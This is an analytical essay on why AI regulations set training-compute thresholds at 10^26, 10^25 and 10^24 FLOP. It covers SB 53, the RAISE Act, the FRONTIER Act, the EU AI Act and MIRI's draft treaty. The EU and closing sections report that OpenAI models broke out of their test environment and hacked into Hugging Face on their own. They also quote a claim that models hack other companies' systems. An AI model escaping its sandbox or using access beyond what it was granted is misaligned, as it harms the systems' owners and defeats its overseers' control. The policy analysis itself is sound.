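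Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law in 2025. It kept the 10^26 FLOP threshold but replaced the test of the model's cost with a test of the company's revenue. According to an earlier California Assembly analysis, a committee added a revenue test of $100 million to avoid burdening smaller start-ups. Legislators raised it to $500 million in response to opposition, according to a later Assembly analysis. They also removed models below the compute threshold from the bill and dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030.

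New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, has the same pair of tests. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026) describes the duties in New York and California, which differ mainly in reporting deadlines. Developers have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident in New York and 15 days in California.

| Rule | Compute test | Money test | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
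| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | more than 10^26 | none | report training plans, security and red-team results |
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | more than 10^26 | model cost more than $100 million | assess risks before use and release, and withhold a model in extreme cases |
| SB 53 | more than 10^26, including fine-tuning | annual revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | publish a safety framework, report incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers |
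| RAISE Act | more than 10^26 | annual revenue above $500 million | publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours |

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, closely resembles these two laws and also takes effect at the start of 2027. It goes further by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028, and is the first state law to do so, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

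South Korea has also adopted this number. Its AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026, and the act's enforcement decree sets safety duties for systems trained with at least 10^26 FLOP.

The state laws copied the order's threshold of 10^26 FLOP, but by then the largest models had passed it. When California enacted SB 53, the largest model in Epoch's data was Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, so the law's threshold was about a fifth of that model's training compute. The EU's threshold was the same fraction of the compute used for the largest model of 2023. When the New York and Illinois laws take effect, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP will be about a tenth of the largest model's compute, if GPT-6 Astra really took close to 10^27 FLOP.

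California legislators repeatedly adjusted the financial test but never changed the compute threshold. That makes sense if their main concern was which companies to cover. Reaching 10^26 FLOP costs $140 million to $490 million at 2026 compute rental prices, which a well-funded start-up can afford, so the compute threshold alone no longer limits the law to a few very large companies. That limit now comes mostly from the revenue test.

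### Lines in the federal bills

Bills in Congress have used the 10^26 threshold since at least 2024. The Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024, a Senate bill, covered models above 10^26 operations if they were general-purpose or designed for sensitive fields such as biology or cyber operations. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal used the same threshold in their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in 2025. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, that bill would require developers above the threshold to submit their models to the Department of Energy for testing before selling them. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported that the two senators were still asking for a vote in September 2026.

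The most detailed use of the line is in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July. Like SB 53, it counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning towards 10^26. It then sorts the developers above the line by money, measured over the previous three years:

- Every developer with a model above the line would have to publish a report on each new frontier model it deploys and report critical safety incidents.
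- A large developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of spending on AI development, would also have to publish and follow a safety framework, register with the government and pay for an annual audit.
- A very large developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of such spending, would also have to hire a licensed outside organisation to assess its risk controls continuously.

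*Congress moves at tech pace*, a 2026 forum post about the bill, estimates that the top group contains about five companies. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Jay Obernolte's office, presents the narrow coverage as a way to spare smaller innovators.

Revenue tests can miss companies that spend heavily on AI but earn little. *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, another forum post, identified this gap in the Great American AI Act, a June 2026 draft that also used 10^26 FLOP. Safe Superintelligence, a company with more than $3 billion in funding and no product, could have trained a model above that threshold and still counted as a small developer. Small developers had to publish reports only when they released something. FRONTIER's spending test looks like a response to this gap, but the July text requires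 a company to meet both the revenue and spending tests, so a company with no revenue would still fall outside the two upper groups however much it spent.

The bill's strongest power would apply to all developers above the compute line, regardless of their finances. According to Lori Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend the development, use or release of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last 45 days, and a final one 90 days, with renewals. The Secretary could not suspend a model trained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, however dangerous it was, because it would fall below the line.

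Trahan has since revised FRONTIER, and two rival bills appeared in late 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company could release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. The comparison gives no compute threshold for any of the three bills, and *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs's office, gives none for the SAFE AI Act. That draft could still lead to compute limits, because it would let a federal agency make companies accept bounds on the inputs to frontier development, which include training compute.

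The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* explains that President Trump's Executive Order 14409, from 2026, instead uses a classified testing process to decide whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model", based on what it can do in cyber operations. This is closer to what Biden's order asked the Secretary of Commerce to work out, at least for cyberattacks. The drawback is that nobody can run such a test until the model exists.

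A draft federal bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress, and that leaked to the press in October 2026, would lower the threshold. It defines frontier models as those above 10^25 FLOP, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised President Trump on AI, objected that 10^25 was no longer the frontier and that the bill would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. Sacks has a point about cost, since a run of that size now costs $14 million to $49 million. But the draft's duties were also light, and Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than FRONTIER. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Anthropic promised to revise the draft after safety advocates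 complained that it would make a dangerous model harder to stop.

### Reasons to start above existing models

According to KSL, Wiener wrote that existing public models had already been tested for highly hazardous capabilities, and that SB 1047's line at 10^26 FLOP was a clear way to exempt many models known to "lack the ability to cause critical harm". On this view, a company should not have to pay for a new risk assessment of a product that millions of people already use without disaster, and the government would learn little from one.

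A threshold above existing models also avoids retroactive duties. Several of the duties in these rules apply before or during training, such as reporting a planned run or protecting the weights from theft during the run, so a developer can't carry them out for a model it has already finished. SB 1047 required a risk assessment before use and release, so with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP it would have needed a special rule for GPT-4, which had been on the market since March 2023. The higher threshold also lets developers know the rules before they commit money to a training run.

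Few models cross a threshold set just above existing ones, at least at first. Kumar and Manning put two models above 10^26 FLOP in April 2025. An agency that has just hired its first technical staff can properly examine those two, but probably not the 30 or so above 10^25. Heim adds that the largest models help regulators anticipate later ones, because smaller and cheaper models tend to gain the same abilities over time.

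Heim also argues that a line just above current models would be hard for companies that rent computing power to evade. If cloud providers must report any customer who trains above the line, a customer might split a run among several providers so that each sees only a part below it. But if the next generation needs ten times as much compute, the customer would have to find more than ten providers with enough chips and make them work together, which would be very hard to do and harder to hide. The argument depends on each generation being about ten times larger than the last. A developer who wants a model only 50 percent above the line needs just two providers.

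Some opponents thought even this threshold was too strict. The venture capitalist Ben Horowitz asked what would happen if curing cancer took a model of 10^26 FLOP, and complained of limits on how much mathematics people may do. This would be a good objection to a ban, but neither the order nor SB 1047 would have stopped anyone from training a model because of its size. The order would have required the developer of the cancer model to report it, and SB 1047 would have required the developer to assess its risks.

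### What the line leaves out

The choice of 10^26 depended on existing models being safe enough to leave alone, and the order did little to check this. It required red-team results only for models above the line, so companies had no duty under that section to send the government their results for GPT-4 or its rivals. Much of the evidence that these models were harmless came from their developers. Heim and Koessler argue for a line at the frontier because governments may want to verify such reports, and their argument applies here. If a model with hundreds of millions of users had been wrongly judged safe, the harm would probably have shown up in public use. But a year or two without a disaster is weak evidence that a model is safe from rare misuse, such as help with a biological weapon.

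Models can also improve after their release. Even the low end of Heim's range for post-training improvements, a factor of five, would take GPT-4 to the equivalent of 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP, just over the threshold. If a new model at 10^26 FLOP deserved the government's attention, a GPT-4 improved that much might have deserved it too, and the gap between GPT-4 and the threshold left no margin for this. Heim doubts that post-training can make up for several generations of scaling, but if a generation is a tenfold increase in compute, this gap was only about two-thirds of a generation on a logarithmic scale.

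The most serious problem is that Wiener's evidence was about particular models, while the line exempts every future model trained with the same amount of compute. Tests on GPT-4 in 2023 are not evidence about a model that a more skilled developer trains with 9 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026. By Anthropic's count, most of its 2026 Claude models are below 10^26, so they are not frontier models under SB 53 or FRONTIER's July text, even though some advanced the frontier of capability. Anthropic is still covered if it has trained at least one model above the line, as Nesov's guesses suggest it has, but the safety framework FRONTIER requires would have to cover only the models above the line.

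Defenders of the line can answer that a company that carefully examines its largest model will learn a lot about its smaller ones. This is probably true when the largest model is also the most capable, but it doesn't apply to a company whose models all stay below the line. DeepSeek-R1 was trained with about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, and could have used more than twenty times as much before reaching the line.

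Critics had raised versions of this objection by 2024. Yacine Jernite of the AI company Hugging Face told the Associated Press that the threshold was set in good faith but was already becoming obsolete, because developers were doing more with smaller models. Jernite also pointed out that a modest-sized model in wide use can affect society more than a huge experimental one. Sara Hooker, who led research at the non-profit arm of the AI company Cohere, saw no clear scientific support for using compute as a proxy for risk and expected the existing thresholds to fail.

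Anthony Aguirre, the director of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigned for SB 1047, accepted that the compute thresholds did not capture exactly what their drafters wanted. But he thought this was a poor argument for having no rule at all, which he suspected was what some opponents wanted. Heim answers Jernite's second point by saying that compute thresholds were never meant to cover harms from how people use AI, which other laws can address. Both replies are fair, but they only defend having a compute threshold in general. A drafter could accept them and still prefer 10^25 FLOP.

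The choice seems defensible for the order itself, which was a first attempt, required only reports, and gave the Secretary of Commerce the job of replacing the number. The risk was that the government would learn too little about models that few people then considered dangerous. In 2026, 10^26 FLOP no longer exempts every model on the market. It covers the largest ones but misses some of the most capable, so repeating the number now needs a different justification.

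The original reasons also don't support moving the line back to just above existing models. The first power of ten above the largest known model is now 10^27, and at that level FRONTIER's emergency power would not cover any model that a developer has publicly reported. To justify that threshold, Congress would have to believe, as Wiener did in 2024, that existing models can't cause serious harm. The sponsors of the new bills clearly don't believe this. Jacobs announced the SAFE AI Act outline with the complaint that companies' models already "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems".

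## Why did the EU choose 10^25 FLOP, a level that existing models had already reached?

EU negotiators reached a deal on the AI Act on 8 December 2023, less than six weeks after President Biden signed Executive Order 14110. GPT-4, the best-known large model at the time, was trained with an estimated 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. The EU set its threshold at 10^25 FLOP, the first power of ten below that estimate, while the executive order had used 10^26, the first one above it.

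Google had announced Gemini two days before the deal. The EU's threshold was about half of GPT-4's training compute and a fifth of Gemini Ultra's, by Epoch's estimates. The estimates are rough, but the one for Gemini Ultra would have to be five times too high for the model to fall below the threshold. The EU's threshold therefore covered the leading models of the day, while the US order's threshold would cover only their successors.

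### A moving definition and a fixed number

The Act has rules for general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and stricter rules for those with "systemic risk". Whether to regulate the developers of such models at all was one of the most contentious and heavily lobbied questions in the negotiations, according to Kutterer's *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act*, and the systemic-risk category arrived only with the December deal. A model enters or leaves it as follows:

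1. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities by comparison: a model has them if it is at least as capable as the leading general-purpose models.
2. Under Article 51(1), a model has systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.
3. Article 51(2) presumes high-impact capabilities in any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP.
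4. Under Article 52, the provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the line, or of learning that a model will cross it. The provider can argue that the model's specific characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk.
5. The Commission can also designate a model below the line, using criteria in Annex XIII such as the number of parameters, the training data, the model's autonomy and its number of users.

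The presumption means the Commission doesn't have to prove anything about a model before the duties apply. The provider has to rebut the presumption, and *Recital 112* of the Act indicates that rebuttals should succeed only "exceptionally".

The standard for high-impact capabilities in Article 3(64) rises whenever someone releases a better model, but the 10^25 FLOP threshold in Article 51(2) stays the same until the Commission amends it. Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, calls the definition in Article 3(64) recursive because it measures advanced models against the most advanced models. A model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP in December 2026 would probably be well behind the leading models. It would then lack high-impact capabilities under a literal reading of Article 3(64), yet Article 51(2) would presume that it has them. If the Commission applied the definition strictly, companies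 outside the top few would routinely succeed in rebutting this presumption.

The definition could also stop covering a model that hasn't changed. GPT-4 was among the most advanced models in 2023 and is far behind in 2026, but it can still help with anything harmful that it could help with then. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a set of questions and answers, offers the possible justification that the set of models with systemic risk may change as the state of the art advances and society adapts. That seems right where people have built defences against what older models can do. But Article 3(64) compares models only with each other, so it would stop covering GPT-4 whether or not those defences existed.

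### What the Commission said in 2023

Commission officials briefed journalists on the Monday after the deal. According to TechCrunch's report, *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time*, they suggested that the 10^25 FLOP threshold was meant to capture the then-current generation of frontier models. They also said the negotiators had not discussed or even considered whether it would apply to GPT-4 or Gemini.

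These two statements are hard to reconcile, because setting a threshold at the current frontier requires some idea of how much compute its models used. Perhaps technical staff proposed the number with those models in mind and the politicians accepted it without going through a list. The officials would not say which products were covered and left providers to assess themselves. Techzine, reporting on the same briefing in *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply*, complained that it was completely unclear whom the stricter rules were for. Deutsch (2023) had already reported in *Here's how the EU will regulate AI tools like OpenAI's ChatGPT*, a Bloomberg story from the day after the deal, that the agreement would limit how the advanced ChatGPT model could operate.

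Later documents support the first statement. The European Commission explains in its current questions and answers that the threshold is meant to capture the most advanced models, and that it may update the number to keep doing so. The AI Act Service Desk's *Recital 111* calls 10^25 an "initial threshold" and describes compute as one of several relevant approximations for capability. Erben and colleagues also infer that the negotiators wanted to capture models at the level of the best ones then available. The Act treats these models as risky because they are more advanced than others, and, as with the US number, none of these sources offers evidence that danger begins at 10^25 FLOP.

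Some experts wanted a lower threshold. In *Statement AI Act Trilogue*, the legal scholar Philipp Hacker (2023) approved of the duties but called 10^25 too high, because only GPT-4, potentially Gemini and perhaps one or two other models exceeded it. Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, a Spanish-language research group on global catastrophes, had suggested 10^24 during the negotiations. In its *Position Paper AI Act Trilogue*, the group counted seven models above that level and thought they might be risky enough to deserve special attention. It warned that an even lower threshold would be harder to enforce and would cover models that were less relevant.

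In 2023, then, a tenfold difference in the threshold affected perhaps three to five models. The choice mattered much more once the number of large models grew. Carey reports that 63 models were at the 10^24 level by December 2024.

### The lower line at 10^23

The stricter rules apply only to general-purpose models, so the EU also had to decide which models are general-purpose. The Act's definition relies on terms like "significant generality", which give developers little guidance. Two days before the deal, the *GPAI Compromise proposal* (2023) had suggested a recital with a rough marker: a model can display significant generality if it has at least a billion parameters and was trained on a large amount of data by self-supervision (learning to predict parts of the data from other parts).

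The Commission converted this idea into compute in its July 2025 guidelines, after a public consultation. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* describes the result, an "indicative criterion" of 10^23 FLOP for models that can generate language, or images or video from text. The formula C ≈ 6ND shows how much data a model with a billion parameters needs to reach that line:

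10^23 ÷ (6 × 10^9) ≈ 1.7 × 10^13 tokens

That is about 17 trillion tokens, slightly more than Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. The anchor is a small model trained on about as much text as a leading one. Larger models reach the same compute with much less text. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and used 3.2 × 10^23 FLOP to train on about 300 billion tokens.

The table shows the resulting tiers, with costs at the 2026 chip rents used in the first section.

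| Training compute | Status under the Act | Anchor | Cost of reaching the tier | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 to 10^25 | general-purpose, if the model generates the listed outputs | a billion-parameter model with a lot of data | $140,000 to $490,000 | technical documentation, copyright policy, summary of training data |
| above 10^25 | presumed to have systemic risk | the most advanced models of 2023 | $14 million to $49 million | also evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, cybersecurity |

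The lower tier, which starts at 10^23 FLOP, mostly requires paperwork, and some open-weight models are exempt from part of it. That exemption ends at 10^25 FLOP, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons' 2025 analysis, *EU AI Act rules on GPAI models under DeepSeek review*. This two-tier structure follows Heim and Koessler's principle that stricter duties should have higher thresholds. Hundreds of models exceed the lower threshold, but a provider wrongly included in that tier loses far less than one wrongly included in the upper tier.

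### Duties for products already in use

A threshold below the training compute of the leading models imposes duties on the providers of products that people already use. The EU's duties are easier to apply to a finished model than the American ones, several of which concerned planned training runs. For example, OpenAI could still test GPT-4 for dangerous capabilities, report incidents and protect the weights from theft after training was complete.

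The duties took effect in August 2025, 20 months after the deal, and Article 111 gives providers until August 2027 to bring older models into compliance. By August 2025, the largest known model, Grok 4, had used about 50 times as much training compute as the threshold. As a result, the rule mainly governs models that came after the 2023 products negotiators had aimed at.

The Commission also had to wait another year for the power to enforce the rules. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The EU can therefore check a developer's safety claims about a model already on the market. The US order provided no way to do this for GPT-4 and its rivals.

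An incident shortly before that date suggests why a government might want this. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face on their own, outside their test environment. According to a Chinese news report, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026), Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of it from a company blog post. On 24 August the AI Office, which oversees these models for the Commission, sent providers its first formal requests for information (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents by late November.

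A threshold that existing models have already passed gives regulators many models to check, which takes staff. Carey put the number of models above 10^25 FLOP at around 25 in 2025, and Epoch counted 33 by the middle of that year. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. That is about one person per model on Epoch's 2025 list, which excludes models released since. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reported criticism in October of the pace and resources of enforcement.

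A threshold set among existing models also invites disputes, because competing models fall just above and just below it. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B is about a fifth below 10^25 FLOP, and Inflection-2.5 could be on either side. When two models on opposite sides of the threshold perform about equally well, only the provider of the one above it has to evaluate and secure its model. That provider has a reason to contest the compute count, and both have a reason to keep their next training runs just under the threshold. A threshold above the frontier avoids most of these problems at first because no models are near it.

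The notice procedure could also cause disputes. Erben and colleagues examined when a provider "knows" that a model will cross the threshold. Three to twelve months before training, the company has only a design concept and an upper limit on its chips. It then settles the architecture and runs smaller experiments to check the plan. It commits the hardware in the last days or weeks before training, and Erben and colleagues think the two-week notice period should start then. But no model exists yet, so a provider who wants to rebut the presumption can't offer test results and would have to argue from comparisons with similar models.

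### The advice to move to 10^26

The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, published the study by Erben and colleagues in October 2025. They mainly recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 FLOP. At 10^25, they argued, the Act would cover too many models, including ones from earlier generations that probably pose no systemic risk, and the regulator could not evaluate them all thoroughly. Their forecast of how many models would exceed 10^25 by August 2026 was so uncertain that its upper end was in the thousands.

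They gave the regulator three main criteria for placing a line:

- It should cover a chosen number of the models with the most training compute.
- It should keep doing so until the next review. Training compute at the frontier grows four- to fivefold a year, or about twofold in six months, so a regulator who reviews the line twice a year should plan for models twice as large as today's.
- It should create no more assessments than the staff can carry out.

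The assessment results would then guide changes to the threshold. If tests keep finding little risk in the covered models, the threshold is probably too low. Erben and colleagues would be much more reluctant to lower it than to raise it, even though capabilities that first appear at the frontier later become available with less compute. They would deal with efficient models by other means and lower the threshold only as a last resort, because a lower threshold would cover many old models along with the few efficient new ones.

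Their advice is close to the 2023 decision, because raising the threshold would have restored its original distance from the frontier. In October 2025, 10^26 FLOP was a fifth of Grok 4's training compute, the same fraction that 10^25 had been of Gemini Ultra's in 2023. This reading is consistent with Heim having co-written both this study and the 2024 paper that favoured a threshold at the frontier.

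Whether to follow the advice depends on the threshold's purpose, which Erben and colleagues left open. A threshold meant to give regulators an early look at new capabilities should rise with the frontier, while one meant to cover every model with a given level of capability should fall as developers learn to reach that level with less compute. The Act's definition of high-impact capabilities fits the first purpose better, since it refers to the most advanced models at any given time.

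Yet by late 2026 a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would serve even that purpose badly, because most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models are below it. The ones that advanced the frontier clearly fit the Act's definition. With the threshold at 10^25, the presumption covers any of them trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, but at 10^26 the Commission would have to designate them one at a time. Erben and colleagues accept that the threshold will miss some models because the Commission can designate them, but their argument works only if the Commission uses that power.

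Erben and colleagues also compared three ways of keeping the threshold up to date. A formula could set it at, say, a tenth of the compute used in the largest known training run. This would track the frontier automatically, but it would leave developers unsure of their duties and tempt leading companies to time their disclosures to shift the threshold. Scheduled reviews allow proper consultation, though companies could plan releases around the dates. A permanent expert body could respond fastest, but it would need more staff and be less predictable for developers. They leaned towards the expert body, with structured reviews twice a year.

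### DeepSeek and the pressure to revise

DeepSeek drew wide attention in January 2025 with R1, which rivalled the leading models but used less than half the training compute set by the EU's threshold. Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier told Pinsent Masons that large numbers of models had probably crossed the threshold, that DeepSeek had shown developers could reach frontier capabilities with less compute, and that officials were watching both developments.

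The first of these is a reason to raise the threshold, and the second is a reason to lower it. The threshold would have to fall below about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to cover R1 by compute alone, which would add many weaker models to an already long list. Politics favoured a higher threshold. In a 2024 report for the Commission, Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, had cited the Act's extra rules for general-purpose models as an example of regulation that holds back innovation, and the Commission's president had promised to cut red tape. Pinsent Masons thought that raising the threshold would fit this promise.

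Designation would avoid the dilemma, because the Commission can designate one efficient model without changing the threshold for everyone else. Regnier's remark about frontier capabilities is close to the wording of Article 3(64), and Pinsent Masons thought it highly likely that the Commission would at least consider designating a mainstream product like DeepSeek's, regardless of its compute.

The Commission made reviewing the compute threshold a priority for 2026, according to an internal note described in LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). According to the same note, it lowered the priority of work on the criteria for systemic risk, although those criteria guide designation. In April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update, that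 tens more models would soon cross the threshold, and that the Commission had not committed to a change. By early December 2026, no new threshold or designation of a model below the current one had become public.

Delay affects providers differently depending on whether their models are above or below the threshold. Providers of older or weaker models above 10^25 FLOP have duties that they may not need, but they can ask for an exemption. Providers of efficient models below it have no systemic-risk duties until the Commission acts. If staff time is short, designating a few strong models below the threshold would therefore probably improve safety more than raising the threshold, though raising it would free staff to make those designations.

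### Objections to a line at the frontier

Carey objects that a threshold derived from past models doesn't identify the risks the law is meant to prevent. A model below 10^25 FLOP could pose a systemic risk if someone built it into critical infrastructure, while a larger one might pose none. Any revision is also based on existing models, so the law can only react to them. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025), from Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, found its expert participants divided over what role compute thresholds should play.

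Heim and Koessler give the usual reply, that compute should be used only to select models for closer examination. This argument is weaker for the EU threshold than for a reporting rule, because all the systemic-risk duties apply as soon as a model crosses the threshold, before anyone has examined it. Still, the first of those duties is to evaluate the model and assess its risks, which is much the same as a closer examination. A provider that finds little risk should then have little to reduce, so the cost of including a harmless model is mostly that of testing it, along with security measures that a company would want anyway for a product that cost tens of millions to train.

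Carey's infrastructure example is harder to answer, because the harm depends on how people use a model. A companion study on this problem by the Joint Research Centre proposes counting a model's users as a further indicator of systemic risk, according to CADE's *EU researchers propose reach as a new measure of systemic risk*. Annex XIII already lists user numbers among the criteria for designation. A user count could cover a popular small model that falls below the compute threshold, but it is available only after release, so it can't replace a threshold that a developer can apply before training.

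Another complaint is that a single upper line imposes the same duties on a model trained with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP as on one trained with nearly 10^27, the reported figure for GPT-6 Astra. The *AAI state of play report* from ICFG, a Brussels think tank, recommends a third tier with a higher line for "severe systemic risks" and requirements meant to limit the formation of dangerous capabilities. With two upper lines, the Commission could concentrate its evaluators on the largest models without exempting those between 10^25 and 10^26 from the existing duties. The efficient Claude models would remain subject to the existing rules but might fall below the new line, so the Commission would again need to designate models for the top tier by capability.

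## Why does the MIRI draft treaty ban training above 10^24 FLOP, far below current models?

MIRI's draft treaty of November 2025 would ban anyone from training a model with more than 10^24 FLOP. That limit is a tenth of the EU's threshold, above which companies may still train models if they manage the risks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition against artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task. The ban would last until people know how to build ASI safely, which could take decades.

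The compute limits come from an earlier version of the draft treaty, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanied the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI. MIRI's May 2026 *Summary* keeps the limits unchanged.

### What Article IV allows and forbids

| Training run | Rule | Cost of reaching the limit at 2026 chip rents |
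|---|---|---|
| up to 10^22 FLOP | no report or approval | $14,000 to $49,000 |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | advance report, approval and monitoring | $1.4 million to $4.9 million |
| above 10^24 FLOP | banned | |
| post-training above 10^23 FLOP | banned | $140,000 to $490,000 |

A developer training in the monitored tier must hand over all the training code, give inspectors access to the data, and estimate the total compute. The run may use only methods on an approved list, so that nobody benefits from research the treaty forbids. The treaty's technical body can ask for copies of the model during training and pause the run if it sees worrying abilities. It can also test the finished models, which would show whether 10^24 FLOP was starting to produce more capable models than before.

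The monitored tier became much stricter between the two versions. Under the earlier version, a developer could go ahead if a new international agency neither replied nor asked for more time within 30 days. Under the November version, American and Chinese inspectors must both be at the site and approve the run in writing. A run of 10^22 FLOP costs about as much as a car, so the two governments might have to inspect many such runs.

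The technical body can make exceptions for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, even above 10^24 FLOP. The draft treats unauthorised training beyond its limits as an attempt to build ASI. Other countries could then impose sanctions and, as a last resort, attack the hardware with cyber operations or military force, whereas the EU's penalty for breaking its rules on much larger models is a fine.

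The draft lets people keep using existing models. Scher and colleagues estimate that 50 to 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP as of mid-2025. Many are open-weight, and governments have no practical way to stop people from running copies they have already downloaded. Large improvements to these models need many chips, so governments could still prevent them. The draft therefore treats any further training of an existing model as post-training and limits it to 10^23 FLOP.

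For Llama 3.1 405B, the formula C ≈ 6ND shows how much further training that allows:

10^23 ÷ (6 × 4.05 × 10^11) ≈ 4.1 × 10^10 tokens

That is 41 billion tokens, or about 0.3 percent of the text Meta originally used. It is probably enough to teach the model about recent events or a company's own documents, but a major upgrade could take more. If DeepSeek spent about 20 percent of R1's compute on post-training, it used roughly 8 × 10^23 FLOP, eight times the limit, and could not have turned its base model into R1 under this rule.

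Article IV applies the limit to each post-training run and has no rule for adding up successive runs on the same model, a gap negotiators would have to close. A developer could train an old model a hundred times with just under 10^22 FLOP each time, never need approval, and use almost ten times the limit in total.

Arms treaties have set limits below what countries already had. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 made the naval powers scrap dozens of capital ships, and the START treaty of 1991 made the United States and the Soviet Union each phase out more than 4,000 warheads. Scher and colleagues cite both as precedents. The comparison is imperfect, because those treaties removed the excess weapons, whereas the draft would let companies keep using their large models and ban only the training of new ones. No newcomer could then train a rival model. Companies would also have a good reason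 to finish one more large training run before the treaty took effect.

### Five hundred times below the largest model

When MIRI published the draft, the largest known model was Grok 4, trained with about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The ban's threshold was therefore 0.2% of the largest model's training compute, compared with 20% for the EU's threshold in 2023. If GPT-6 Astra took close to 10^27 FLOP, the largest model now uses almost a thousand times the ban's threshold. Even GPT-3's training compute falls in the monitored tier, so a developer would need permission from two governments to train an equivalent model.

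These ratios exaggerate how weak the permitted models would be. DeepSeek-R1 rivalled the leading models with about four times the compute the ban allows, and gpt-oss-120B used about five times the limit. Scher and colleagues describe 10^24 FLOP as slightly below what it took to train models near the state of the art in August 2025. MIRI's post *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* calls the limit far lower than the frontier. Both descriptions are accurate because the limit is close to R1's training compute but far below that of Grok 4, which used more than a hundred times as much as R1.

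The limit is therefore based partly on existing models, like the American and European ones. Scher and colleagues write that they judge how much computing appears safe partly from how existing models perform, at least with the methods of mid-2025. They would rather limit capabilities directly, but they fear that a dangerous model might be impossible to contain by the time anyone could test it.

### MIRI's reasons for a low line

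MIRI wants the world to have the most advanced AI it can without substantially increasing the risk of catastrophe. Nobody knows how much compute it takes to train ASI, or an AI that can do AI research by itself, and nobody can yet predict it from the performance of smaller models. MIRI calls its choice a gamble. It bets that nobody can train ASI with 10^24 FLOP and the methods known when the treaty begins. It makes a similar bet at 10^22 FLOP, because nobody would check smaller runs for methods developed in secret.

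This uncertainty is a reason for caution, but not for choosing 10^24 over 10^23 or 10^25. By late 2025 xAI had trained a model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP and it was not ASI, which is some evidence that the danger point was higher, though a more skilled developer might have got more out of the same compute. A limit of 10^26 would already have been a fifth of what xAI used, so MIRI needs other reasons to set it a hundred times lower.

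One reason for the low limit is that the leading models may already be close to dangerous capabilities. In 2025 companies had begun to say they couldn't rule out that their models would give novices substantial help with biological or chemical weapons. There was anecdotal evidence that AI was speeding up AI development inside the companies, and OpenAI planned to have a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. MIRI is particularly concerned about automated research. The draft also bans research that would make AI more capable or cheaper to train, and governments can try to enforce that ban by tracking the fairly small number of people with the right skills. Tracking them would not be enough if anyone could download a model that does the research.

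Events since then, such as the OpenAI models' break-in at Hugging Face, have strengthened this reason. But they also undermine another part of the draft, which lets people keep running existing models because in August 2025 these did not obviously seem able to contribute much to creating ASI. Scher and colleagues accept that once models can contribute much, governments must control how people use AI as well as how they train it, which requires much more invasive monitoring. If the models of late 2026 can already do this, a ban on training is no longer enough, whatever the compute limit.

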